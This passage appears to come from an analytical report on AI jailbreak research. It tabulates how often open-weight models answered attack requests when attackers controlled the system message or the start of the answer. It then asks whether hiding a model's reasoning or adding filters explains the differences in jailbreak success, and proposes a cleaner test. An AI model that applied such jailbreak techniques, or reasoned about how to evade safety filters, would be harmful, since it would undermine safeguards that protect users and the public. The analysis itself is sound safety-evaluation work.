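| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes, for anyone who runs the weights | None that stopped the attacks | Official service, including control of the system message and the start of the answer | 98% to 100% of requests answered |
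| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | None, unless whoever runs the weights adds them | Control of the start of the answer | Up to 99.4% of requests answered |

Hiding the reasoning is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning is about as well hidden as that of the Claude and GPT models, yet one search found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for the other two. Differences in the models' outer defences match these results better, though not perfectly, given how well Sol held up against chemistry jailbreaks.

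The two models with readable reasoning did very badly, but they also lacked effective filters and the attackers had more control over them, so their results don't show that hiding reasoning helps. The attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't depend on its reasoning. One was a finished prompt written for a different model, so it would have worked just as well if DeepSeek had hidden its reasoning.

FAR.AI's search could not have detected a benefit from hiding the reasoning, even if there was one. Hiding the reasoning mainly deprives an attacker of feedback, and Timm and colleagues used fixed prompts that were not adjusted in response to feedback. Any test that runs a set list of prompts has the same limitation.

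Other comparisons change several things at once. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 in two set-ups, one hosted by Moonshot with reasoning on and its filter running, and the other hosted by a third party with reasoning off and no filter. If the first set-up resists more jailbreaks, either the filter or the reasoning could be the cause. The comparison also can't show the effect of hiding reasoning, because the second set-up turned reasoning off instead of hiding it.

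None of the tests in this section varies only whether the attacker can read the reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a practical choice for such a test because a tester could run it behind any filter and withhold the reasoning from one group of attackers. Every commercial product combines hidden reasoning with filters, and this test would separate their effects, though the result might not carry over to Claude or GPT.

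FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, who co-authored the leaderboard, was until recently pessimistic about stopping determined misuse. He is more hopeful in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* because models now reason before they answer, and providers can monitor both the reasoning and the models' internal states. Providers can do this monitoring without hiding the reasoning from users.
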